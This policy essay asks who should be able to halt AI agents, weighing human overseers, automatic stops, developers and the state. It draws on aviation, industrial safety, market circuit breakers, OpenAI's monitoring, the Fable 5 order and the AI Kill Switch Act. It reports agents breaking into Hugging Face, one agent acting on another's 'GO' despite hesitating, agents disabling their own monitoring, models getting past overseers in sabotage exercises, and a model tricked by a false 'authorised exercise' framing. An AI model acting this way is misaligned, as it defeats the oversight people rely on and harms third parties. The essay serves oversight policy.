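However, uneventful landings are a problem for anyone writing an advance delegation. The crew learns from each one that the limit is overcautious, so they are likely to continue on the rare occasion when it isn't. If a deployer tells its overseer to halt an AI agent at every anomaly, the overseer will probably start letting the agent continue within months. A few triggers that the overseer believes in would work better. Perez notes that aviation has responded with automated warnings that pilots find difficult to ignore.

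### Automation bias

The pilots knew their approach was unstable, but an overseer may not realise that anything is wrong, because the machine gives no sign of it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's wrong advice, sometimes despite contrary evidence. People can also err by overriding a machine that is right.

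A comparison of two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, shows how much the organisation matters. The technology is similar. Both systems can identify a target, recommend an attack, or fire by themselves while a human can still halt the engagement. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide, and critics faulted the Army's training for favouring rote drills over judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of them involving coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of these incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had confirmed the mistaken target.

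The Navy gave more of the work to people. Several qualified sailors help identify a radar track, and they are taught that parts of the system can fail. But in 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a military aircraft descending.

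This comparison covers only a handful of disasters in different wars, so it can't establish which approach is safer, but it does undermine the idea that a human confirmation step is a safeguard in itself. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who called a semi-automatic system with badly trained staff "de facto a fully automated system". The Vincennes case also shows that sailors trained to doubt the machine can be wrong when it is right.

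In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to receive either ordinary ChatGPT recommendations or a set with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with the ordinary recommendations and 73.3% with the faulty set. All the doctors had completed twenty hours of training in using AI and were free to ignore the advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but the faulty advice still made the doctors less accurate.

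The doctors in that trial judged written cases one at a time, with nothing else going on. Someone overseeing an AI agent has to watch a long sequence of actions, almost all of them fine. That should be harder, because attention fades when a task rarely calls for action. Perez describes 2024 sabotage exercises in which AI models got past their human overseers, and he attributes this as much to inattentive and trusting evaluators as to the models' skill.

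Overseers can also lose the skill to do the work themselves. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice led to inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft and did not recover, despite a stall warning. Kahn and colleagues report a concern that automation had left pilots with too little practice at flying in difficult conditions. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern at four Polish colonoscopy centres. After the centres introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. If the effect is real, a company that appoints its best engineer to oversee an agent may find after a year that the engineer has become somewhat worse at the work the agent does.

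### Tempe and the complaint about blame

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and relied on the safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who was looking down at her phone for most of the final seconds. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

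The board named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its operators and a lack of adequate ways to address their complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

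Madeleine Elish and Tim Hwang called someone in this position a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for a system without really controlling it. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price took up the term and warned, in a passage Perez cites, that designers have an incentive to keep a human in the loop even when that person can't intervene effectively. Ben Green examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and found that they legitimize the algorithms by requiring checks that people can't perform. Oktenli similarly objects that a military commander "owns the consequence but never owned the decision" if a system finishes acting before anyone can intervene.

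This complaint only partly fits the Tempe crash. Vasquez had a brake pedal, a steering wheel and every right to use them, but she was streaming a television show. Uber, however, had her sit alone at night and watch a car that nearly always drove itself correctly, which is the sort of job at which people predictably fail. Both Vasquez and Uber could have prevented the death, but only Uber could have changed the conditions for every other operator in the fleet.

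The complaint applies fully to an overseer who can't act in time, or who has to ask permission from the people whose project they would be stopping. An organisation shouldn't say that such a person has override authority. If it can't give them the means to stop the system, it should assign the stop function elsewhere and describe their job as monitoring.

### What can make an overseer better

Supporters of the trained operator can reply that in most of these failures an organisation had trained its people badly, overloaded them or frightened them, and could have done otherwise. The reply is persuasive about workload. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two operators in each car and closer monitoring of their attention. For AI agents, the obvious step is to stop asking people to approve everything. If a deployer lets an agent take reversible actions freely and sends only the serious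 ones to a person, as Oktenli proposes for weapons, requests will be rare enough for the person to think about each one.

The evidence on training is weaker. Telling people about automation bias, which is roughly what Article 14 envisages, seems to do little by itself. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them about 90% of the time. A short test of their implicit associations beforehand reduced the bias by 13%, which is useful but leaves most of the problem in place. Cullen wanted managers to practise the decisions themselves, which is more demanding than a briefing. For the overseer of an AI agent, this would mean regularly facing planted errors and having to stop the agent, which would also keep their skills from fading.

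Protection from reprisal is probably necessary, but it isn't enough. Many airlines already promise not to punish a crew for going around, and the crews mostly land anyway. In other industries, workers fear the reprisal itself. Cullen told a conference in Aberdeen that workers afraid of recrimination needed "real freedom to speak out", The Press and Journal reported. He still had doubts about whether they had it when the oil industry launched a new safety resource years after his inquiry, according to the BBC's *Piper Alpha judge worries that workers still fear raising concerns*. A clause in an advance delegation can't remove that fear on its own, because staff will judge the promise by what happens to the first person who shuts down something profitable and turns out to have been wrong.

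## The case for a stop that needs no human decision

Even an alert, well-trained overseer with no fear of reprisal needs time to read a warning and work out what it means. Some systems do their harm in less time. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes because of faulty software, and a runaway chemical reaction can burst a vessel much faster. Engineers can decide in advance when to stop such systems. They choose a measurable sign of danger, and a machine halts the system whenever that sign appears.

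AI agents can also act too fast for a person to intervene. During the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the agents uploaded a malicious data file at 04:35 UTC on 11 July. By 04:38 they had obtained internal configuration data from one of Hugging Face's servers, and by 05:04 working passwords were on their shared message board, according to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes another agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Someone who saw an alert only after a lunch break would have been too late to intervene in either case.

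### How a chemical plant stops itself

Chemical plants have relied on automatic stops for decades. A safety instrumented system consists of sensors, a controller and valves that serve only to bring a process to a safe state when a reading passes a limit. Engineers keep it separate from the ordinary control system, which adjusts the process from minute to minute, so that one fault doesn't disable both.

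Some reactors will burst if too much feed raises the pressure. Sensors on the vessel send continuous pressure readings to the safety controller, which compares them with a limit set well below what the vessel can withstand. Any sensor can fail, so important functions often use three, and the controller acts when at least two read too high. If each sensor has a 1% chance of giving a false alarm and a 1% chance of missing a real surge, the chance that at least two are wrong is about 0.03% for each kind of error. This reduction depends on the sensors failing independently, so the extra two don't help if one technician miscalibrates all three.

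The last part is the feed valve. A strong spring pushes it towards closed, and compressed air holds it open. The air stays in place only while the controller sends current to a small electrical valve. To stop the feed, the controller cuts the current, which lets the air escape and the spring close the valve. A power cut, a severed cable or a failed controller has the same effect, because each also stops the current. Engineers call this design "de-energise to trip". It doesn't suit equipment that needs power to do its job, such as a pump that sprays water on a fire.

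If a plant must shut down in a fixed order, its designers program that order into the controller. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems, grades each safety function by how often it may fail when needed. At the first level, a safety function must work in more than nine emergencies out of ten, and at the third, in more than 999 out of 1,000. Engineers can claim these figures only if they regularly test parts that may otherwise sit idle for years.

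### How a stock market stops itself

US stock exchanges halt trading when the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, falls too far below its previous close. The thresholds are public, and nobody has to approve the halt.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 pm | From 3:25 pm to the 4:00 pm close |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
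| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day. After a halt, exchanges reopen with auctions, which collect buy and sell orders and set a price for each stock. The 7% threshold halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

A separate mechanism covers individual shares. For most of the day, a large company's shares can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading in those shares pauses for five minutes.

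The best evidence that a very short stop can help comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. At 2:45 pm an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds, less time than a committee would need to convene. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to climb. But the pause covered only futures, and many individual shares kept falling, a few of them to a penny. Regulators later added pauses for individual shares.

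### OpenAI's thirty minutes

OpenAI wants something similar for its own agents, but people still make the decision. The company told two members of Congress on 2 September 2026 that it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). On 26 August, OpenAI had already written that it was building towards monitoring with "tiered responses for misalignment", which means an agent acting against its developer's or user's intentions, and that its end goal was fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues.

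OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains how the monitoring works. Detectors that use little compute inspect the model's internal activity at every token, a small chunk of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute and examine the agent's actions, its written reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something. For the most serious alerts, the system pages safety, security and research staff at any hour. If they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

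This is a good default. Staff on the Claymore platform treated uncertainty about the fire on the neighbouring platform as a reason to keep pumping, whereas OpenAI's staff are supposed to pause when they are unsure. But the two half-hours add up to an hour, and the pause itself takes more time. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, points out that OpenAI has published a time for checking an alert but not for the whole path from alert to stopped agent. On 11 July the agents took only 29 minutes to get from an uploaded file to shared passwords.

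OpenAI would reply that the alert should come much earlier. Its monitors weren't running on those evaluations, but it estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, since the agents first spent days trading notes and probing OpenAI's own systems, but it is probably optimistic because OpenAI made it after studying the incident in detail.

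According to the technical report, OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it pages don't respond within a short time, and on tools to halt every evaluation of a given type at once. The automatic stop would work even if the named operator was asleep. OpenAI had not announced a fully autonomous shutdown by 29 October, when its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described four automated layers of monitoring followed by a human response.

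### Someone still chooses the threshold

An automatic stop still depends on a human decision made in advance. Someone has to choose the threshold, such as a pressure limit or a percentage fall in share prices, and can choose badly. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The thresholds were so close together that traders had good reason to sell as soon as the first halt ended, before the second closed the market. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended the scheme.

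The person who sets the threshold often works for a company that loses money from each stop, and so may be tempted to set it too high. OpenAI, for example, writes its own definition of a severe alert. Chemical companies face the same temptation, but they work to a published standard and outsiders can check their calculations. No equivalent exists yet for deciding how suspiciously an agent must behave before it loses access to its tools.

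False alarms push thresholds up. If a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day and a monitor wrongly stops one in a thousand, the company will have about 300 needless stops a month. If an agent seriously misbehaves once a month, staff will see roughly 300 false alarms for each real one, and they will soon ask somebody to make the monitor less sensitive. OpenAI's layered design is a sensible response, because investigators that use more computing power can dismiss many false alarms before anyone has to stop work. The design takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20% of the amount used to run the models it monitors.

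In a factory or refinery, a needless stop can also be dangerous, because restarting a plant is one of the riskier parts of running it. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, happened while operators were starting up a unit.

Uber's test car in Tempe shows what can happen when engineers worry too much about false alarms. Its software delayed braking for one second after recognising an emergency, so that the car wouldn't brake hard for a hazard that wasn't there. The engineers also meant the delay to give the operator time to take over. In the fatal crash, the delay began 1.2 seconds before impact, and the operator was distracted.

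### The 737 MAX

A more serious objection is that a machine with the power to overrule people can itself go wrong. Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so it lacked the protection that a chemical plant gets from comparing three.

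In October 2018, on Lion Air Flight 610, that sensor gave false readings from take-off, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the sea. A similar failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The pilots could override MCAS, but doing so was complicated. On earlier 737s, pulling back hard on the control column interrupted automatic movements of the tail, but it didn't interrupt MCAS. Thumb switches on the column did, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. To stop it for good, the crew had to recognise the problem as a "runaway stabiliser", a fault with its own checklist. They then had to bring the tail back into position with the thumb switches, flip two cutout switches between the seats to disconnect the tail's motor, and adjust the tail by hand with a wheel for the rest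 of the flight. Boeing had assumed that pilots would start to respond correctly within about four seconds, but it had left MCAS out of their manuals, and the bad sensor was setting off several other warnings at the same time.

The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They had a third pilot in the cockpit, used the cutout switches and landed safely. The next day, the captain countered MCAS with his thumb switches more than twenty times before handing over to the first officer, and neither of them used the cutout switches. The Ethiopian Airlines crew used them, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast, with its tail so far out of position, that they couldn't turn the trim wheel by hand. They apparently reconnected the electric motor to help move the tail, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

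Boeing had to rewrite the software before regulators lifted the grounding that followed. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree too much. It acts once for each event, and it can't move the tail further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column.

These changes suggest that a machine can be allowed to take the controls if it intervenes only when necessary and the pilot can easily cancel it. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have a system that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted. It rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb and hands back control. It has saved more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness. It intervenes only at the last moment when a climb can still prevent a crash. The pilot can cancel it with a switch on the stick, whereas 737 MAX pilots in 2018 needed a checklist to stop a system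 that their manual didn't mention.

### The safety layer as a target

Attackers can target the automatic stop itself. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached the controllers of its safety instrumented system and installed malware that researchers later named Triton. The intruders apparently made a mistake, which led the controllers' internal checks to detect an error and shut down part of the plant. Engineers investigating the shutdown eventually found the intrusion. The attack injured nobody. In 2020, the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institute that it linked to the malware.

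An intruder who controls a safety system can shut a plant down for no reason, which is expensive but obvious. Secretly disabling the system is worse, because operators will run the plant closer to its limits if they believe the system will protect against their mistakes. The usual defences are to keep the safety controllers off the ordinary network and to require someone to be physically present to reprogram them.

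With AI agents, the threat can come from the agent itself. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents weakened the monitoring meant to catch them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Outsiders can also trick a model into ignoring its own limits. Writing for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli describes a 2025 cyberattack on about thirty organisations in which the attackers convinced an AI model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. He concludes that the binding check on an agent's actions should sit outside the model, ideally in hardware that the agent doesn't control. Perez reaches a similar view from research on building agents that reliably accept being switched off. Since nobody can yet guarantee that an agent's design will make it accept this, he wants external safeguards that work without its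 cooperation.

A fairly simple way to build such a stop is to copy the spring-loaded valve. A deployer could give an agent credentials that expire every few minutes unless an independent monitor renews them. If the monitor crashed or someone disabled it, the agent would lose its access, just as the valve closes when the current fails. Every fault in the monitor would also interrupt the agent's work, so this design suits agents that can do serious damage better than those that do low-risk work such as managing calendars.

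### Stopping first and asking afterwards

Many of these objections are weaker if the machine only stops the system and a person decides whether to resume. A false alarm then leads to a delay and a review. The person can also think without the harm continuing.

Safety instrumented systems commonly work this way. After a trip, the feed valve stays shut until an operator resets it, and engineers can set the controller to block the reset while the pressure is still too high. Stock exchanges, by contrast, end their 15-minute halts automatically. A timer is reasonable for a market, where the halt is meant to give thousands of traders time to reconsider, but it would be a poor way to restart a reactor or an agent that has been deleting files.

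OpenAI already gives some customers a stop that needs no human decision. Its *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* describes a system that halts agents running on its Astra models when they may have misread their instructions in a risky situation, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. If the task can continue, the user reads an explanation, compares it with what they wanted and chooses whether to let the agent carry on. OpenAI advises users who are unsure to leave the agent stopped. The monitoring stays on after a restart and can pause the agent again.

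OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes the system's gaps for software developers. The monitoring runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action may be complete before the stop arrives, and the stop doesn't undo it. Some ways of connecting to the models produce an alert without a stop, and one older interface isn't covered. Developers generally can't resume a stopped conversation through OpenAI's programming interface, so they can lose the whole task to a false alarm there. On mobile, OpenAI can't always give a detailed explanation, and it ends the chat instead of pausing it.

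The explanation matters because people restart a system badly when they misunderstand why it stopped. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, emergency pumps came on automatically to cool the reactor. The operators misread the water level as too high and sharply cut the flow, and part of the core melted. The automatic response had been correct, and trained people with the authority to override it made the accident much worse.

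People restarting an AI agent usually want the task finished, and after a dozen false alarms, many will probably click "continue" without reading the findings. That may be acceptable for a personal assistant, but if an agent has access to a company's payments, someone who isn't waiting for the result should have to approve the restart and record what they checked. OpenAI has promised clearer internal rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but it hasn't published the names of the roles.

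## The case for the developer or the state

A flaw in an AI model can affect thousands of deployers, whereas a spring-loaded valve protects one reactor and OpenAI's precautionary pause halts one customer's agent. If each deployer had to notice the flaw and stop its own agents, the harm would continue until the slowest one acted. The developer can usually stop the model for all of them at once. The state can order the developer to do so and, if the law allows it, fine the developer for refusing.

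### What the developer can reach

Most companies that use Claude or ChatGPT don't have a copy of the model. Their software sends requests to servers that the developer or a cloud company runs. The developer can refuse all of those requests, or only those from a particular account or on a particular subject. Users everywhere lost access to Fable 5 within about five hours of the US government's order to Anthropic on 12 June 2026, and deployers didn't have to do anything.

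The developer is also best placed to find a remedy milder than a shutdown, which is all an official with only an off switch can impose. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's staff tried the report's one attack demonstration on eight other models, and all eight could produce it. They then trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognise the technique. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and passes the request to an older model, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often.

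But Amazon's researchers found the bypass after Anthropic and its outside testers had spent thousands of hours looking for weaknesses. The developer knows the model better than anyone else, but still learns important things about it from outsiders. The developer also can't always shut a model down. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model without the developer's consent.

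### What the companies have promised

A developer's ability to stop a model is less useful if the company hasn't decided when it would do so. The safety frameworks that Perez compared mostly govern decisions about whether to train or release a model, and they have no provision for halting one that is already running.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to withdrawing a released model and substituting a less capable one if the model turned out to need stronger safeguards and Anthropic couldn't put adequate temporary measures in place. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, calls for halting further development of models with "critical" capabilities until suitable safeguards exist. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework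 makes release depend on an approved safety case, a reasoned argument that the risks are acceptable. Its September 2025 version added the risk that a model might interfere with attempts to shut it down, but it didn't add a procedure for deciding on a shutdown.

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed something closer to a trigger. It wants to score each new jailbreak (a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards) on four criteria: how much capability it unlocks, for how many tasks, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. For the worst class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate a power grid, Anthropic promises to start "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms the severity. The proposal leaves open whether these would include taking the model offline.

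Developers do sometimes stop without having made such promises, as OpenAI did when it paused training in September. But customers and neighbours can't plan around a decision the company makes case by case, and nobody outside can hold the company to it.

### The Pentagon's objection

Some customers don't want the developer to have any access to their systems. Anthropic had sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models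 was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

Whatever the Pentagon's motives, the concern is reasonable. If a supplier could shut off a commander's planning software because it disapproves of the mission, the commander depends on people outside the chain of command. A hospital or a power company could have the same worry. The customer can avoid this dependence by running the model on its own isolated servers, but then no outsider can stop the model if the customer misuses it or fails to notice a fault.

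The military should probably hold the power to stop autonomous weapons, because a developer can't see the battlefield or judge what a sudden halt would do there. For most other customers, a contract could list the events that allow the developer to cut off service, and could require the developer to give notice except in an emergency. The customer would be delegating the decision to the developer in advance, and the notice would give the customer time to arrange a fallback.

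### Why a company may wait too long

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage next week, and the developer would have to pay $1 billion of that. The expected damage is $100 million, but the developer's share is only $10 million. If withdrawing the model for the week would cost the developer $50 million in sales, it is better off keeping the model running, even though withdrawal would avoid twice that much in expected damage. A conscientious company might withdraw the model anyway and lose customers to a less conscientious one. This is the main argument for giving the state override authority.

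Boeing had a similar incentive to keep the 737 MAX flying, since the grounding cost it around $20 billion. The regulator was slow too. After the Lion Air crash in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that an unmodified fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. China grounded the MAX the next day, and Britain and the European Union did so on 12 March, while the FAA still said it had no basis for an order. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, citing satellite data and evidence from the crash site that linked the two accidents. By then Boeing was also recommending a suspension.

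The state's case doesn't depend on officials being quicker or wiser than engineers. In 2019 it helped that several states could each ground the Boeing 737 MAX without the others' consent. The FAA's order was also fairly easy to defend. It covered two versions of the aircraft with a suspected common fault, and in November 2020 the agency published conditions for their return that included new software, rewiring, pilot training and a test flight for each aircraft.

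### The Gulf drilling moratorium

The US government had a harder time defending a broader stop in 2010. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for six months, halting work on 33 exploratory wells. Companies that served the rigs sued, and in June a federal judge, Martin Feldman, blocked the moratorium. He found that the department had not adequately explained why one rig's failure justified stopping all of them, or why it had set the threshold at 500 feet of water. The department's report had also implied that outside engineers endorsed the moratorium. They had reviewed the report's safety recommendations but not the six-month halt, and several objected publicly.

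The department issued a new suspension in July, this time based on the type of drilling equipment, and lifted it in October. The rigs stayed mostly idle throughout, so the companies did little drilling even though they had won in court. A court victory may come too late to help a business that loses money every day.

The moratorium was reasonable. When the department imposed it, the well was still leaking, nobody knew whether other rigs had the same weakness, and the response crews would already have been busy if a second spill had occurred. Such uncertainty can justify a broad stop for a short time. The department's mistake was claiming more expert support than it had.

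### A Friday in June

The government's order to Anthropic had a narrower target than the Gulf moratorium and much less public justification. Nolan (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the bypass with senior officials on 11 June, and that fears of unauthorised Chinese access also contributed to the order.

Accounts differ on how long Anthropic had to respond. Politico, as relayed by Digital Today, reported that the administration first asked Anthropic to take the models down voluntarily within 24 hours, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the government's call after about an hour and a quarter. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an official who said talks had gone on for hours early on Friday. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm, allowed 90 minutes and gave no details of the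 threat. These accounts may describe different stages of the same argument. The written directive arrived at 5:21 pm, and Fable went offline at about 10 pm.

The directive was an export control, a kind of law meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called it an escalation in the use of these controls on advanced AI models. Perez notes that an executive order on AI, signed shortly before, expressly declined to authorise mandatory approval of new models and supplied no legal basis for the directive. An export control was also an odd choice because it restricted access by nationality. It applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, but Americans lost access only because the company couldn't check nationality. A developer with good identity checks could have kept serving Americans,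 some of whom could presumably have used the same bypass.

Anthropic complied with the directive and objected to it on the same day. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company argued that if this became the general standard for withdrawing a model, it would halt nearly all new releases. Administration officials said Anthropic had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity and hadn't taken the matter seriously, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A company's attitude is a poor reason to cut off its customers, although it may explain why the officials stopped negotiating.

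The blogger thezvi, one of the order's harshest critics, accepted the principle behind it. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, he concluded that there had been no jailbreak, but he still thought that Anthropic should have taken Fable down when asked and that the White House needs to be able to demand this when it has a good reason.

The government let the models return in stages, approving Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifting the controls on both models on 30 June. By then researchers at the Commerce Department had tested the new classifier. The company also promised government evaluators early access to powerful new models, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It is unclear which of these promises the government demanded. A company whose main product is offline will agree to a lot, which is a reason to publish the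 conditions for bringing a model back along with the order.

The government did not always need an order. Perez describes how OpenAI protested but delayed its GPT-5.6 model that summer at the administration's request, under voluntary agreements.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

On 23 July 2026, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would give the Department of Homeland Security a defined power to order a shutdown. The main provisions of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the text Lieu posted, are as follows.

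| Part of the bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Covered firms | Cover a firm that offers others an AI system whose development took over $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, if the firm and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year |
| Capacity to stop | Require the firm to be able to stop the model running, end all user access, suspend one account or pattern of use, and shut the system down |
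| Milder measures | Make the department consider requiring intermediate steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving users to a backup |
| Reports | Give the firm 15 days to report an incident after learning of it |
| Triggers | Count as incidents: interference with a lawful shutdown instruction; concealment by the system from a monitor or shutdown mechanism; loss of control, meaning pursuit of an unintended goal; and unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million of damage |
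| Emergency order | Let the department order proportionate action after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| After the order | Make the firm preserve the model and its operating data, notify users and confirm that it has complied; the department then verifies this and reports to Congress |
| Appeal | Give the firm 48 hours to seek reconsideration and 60 days to go to court; the order stays in force during reconsideration |
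| Penalties | Allow fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions |

The best argument for the bill is that it would put a way to stop an AI system in place before anyone needs it. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu observed that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) objects that the scheme would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. Most regulation, including the grounding of aircraft, also relies on such cooperation, which is why the duty to verify compliance matters.

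The triggers are a bigger weakness. The department could issue an emergency order only after finding that an incident "has occurred", so a credible warning would not be enough. Most of the triggers don't require damage, which helps, but the bill excludes events in structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began in such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that break-in. The bill probably wouldn't have authorised the June order either, because the worry then was about people tricking a model, not a model escaping control.

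Fable 5 might also have fallen outside the bill because it was three days old when the order came, so it had no revenue in the previous calendar year. That depends on whether "such technology" means one model or the whole product line. The department could fix this, since the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

The fines would affect firms unevenly. A firm at the $500 million threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a fine of $20 million a day would ruin it. A firm that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from its model takes in more than $20 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay than to stop. The Attorney General could ask a court to force compliance, but that takes time.

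The bill also sets no expiry date for an emergency order and no standard for lifting one. If the department doesn't answer a request for reconsideration within five days, the request counts as refused. An order could therefore outlast the danger because nobody in the department reviewed it. It would be better to make the department justify keeping an order, for example by ending it automatically after two weeks unless the department renews it and publishes its reasons.

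In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. PolicyRisk lists cosponsors from both parties, added as late as 5 October, and no recorded votes. Lieu, elected House Democratic caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends.

### California and the rival federal bills

On 18 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to recommend new AI safety rules by 16 November, including a way to require a kill switch. Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill that would have required one. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) attributes the change to public alarm over rogue AI agents. The order itself did not require a kill switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

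Under recommendations published on 18 November, which are not yet law, companies would develop independently verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the shutdown power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down, and to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

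Making the state's power a backup is a sensible way to combine the two candidates. The developer acts first because it has the controls and the knowledge, and the state steps in if the developer refuses. The arrangement needs a deadline, because without one a company can delay the state's intervention by continuing to investigate and never refusing.

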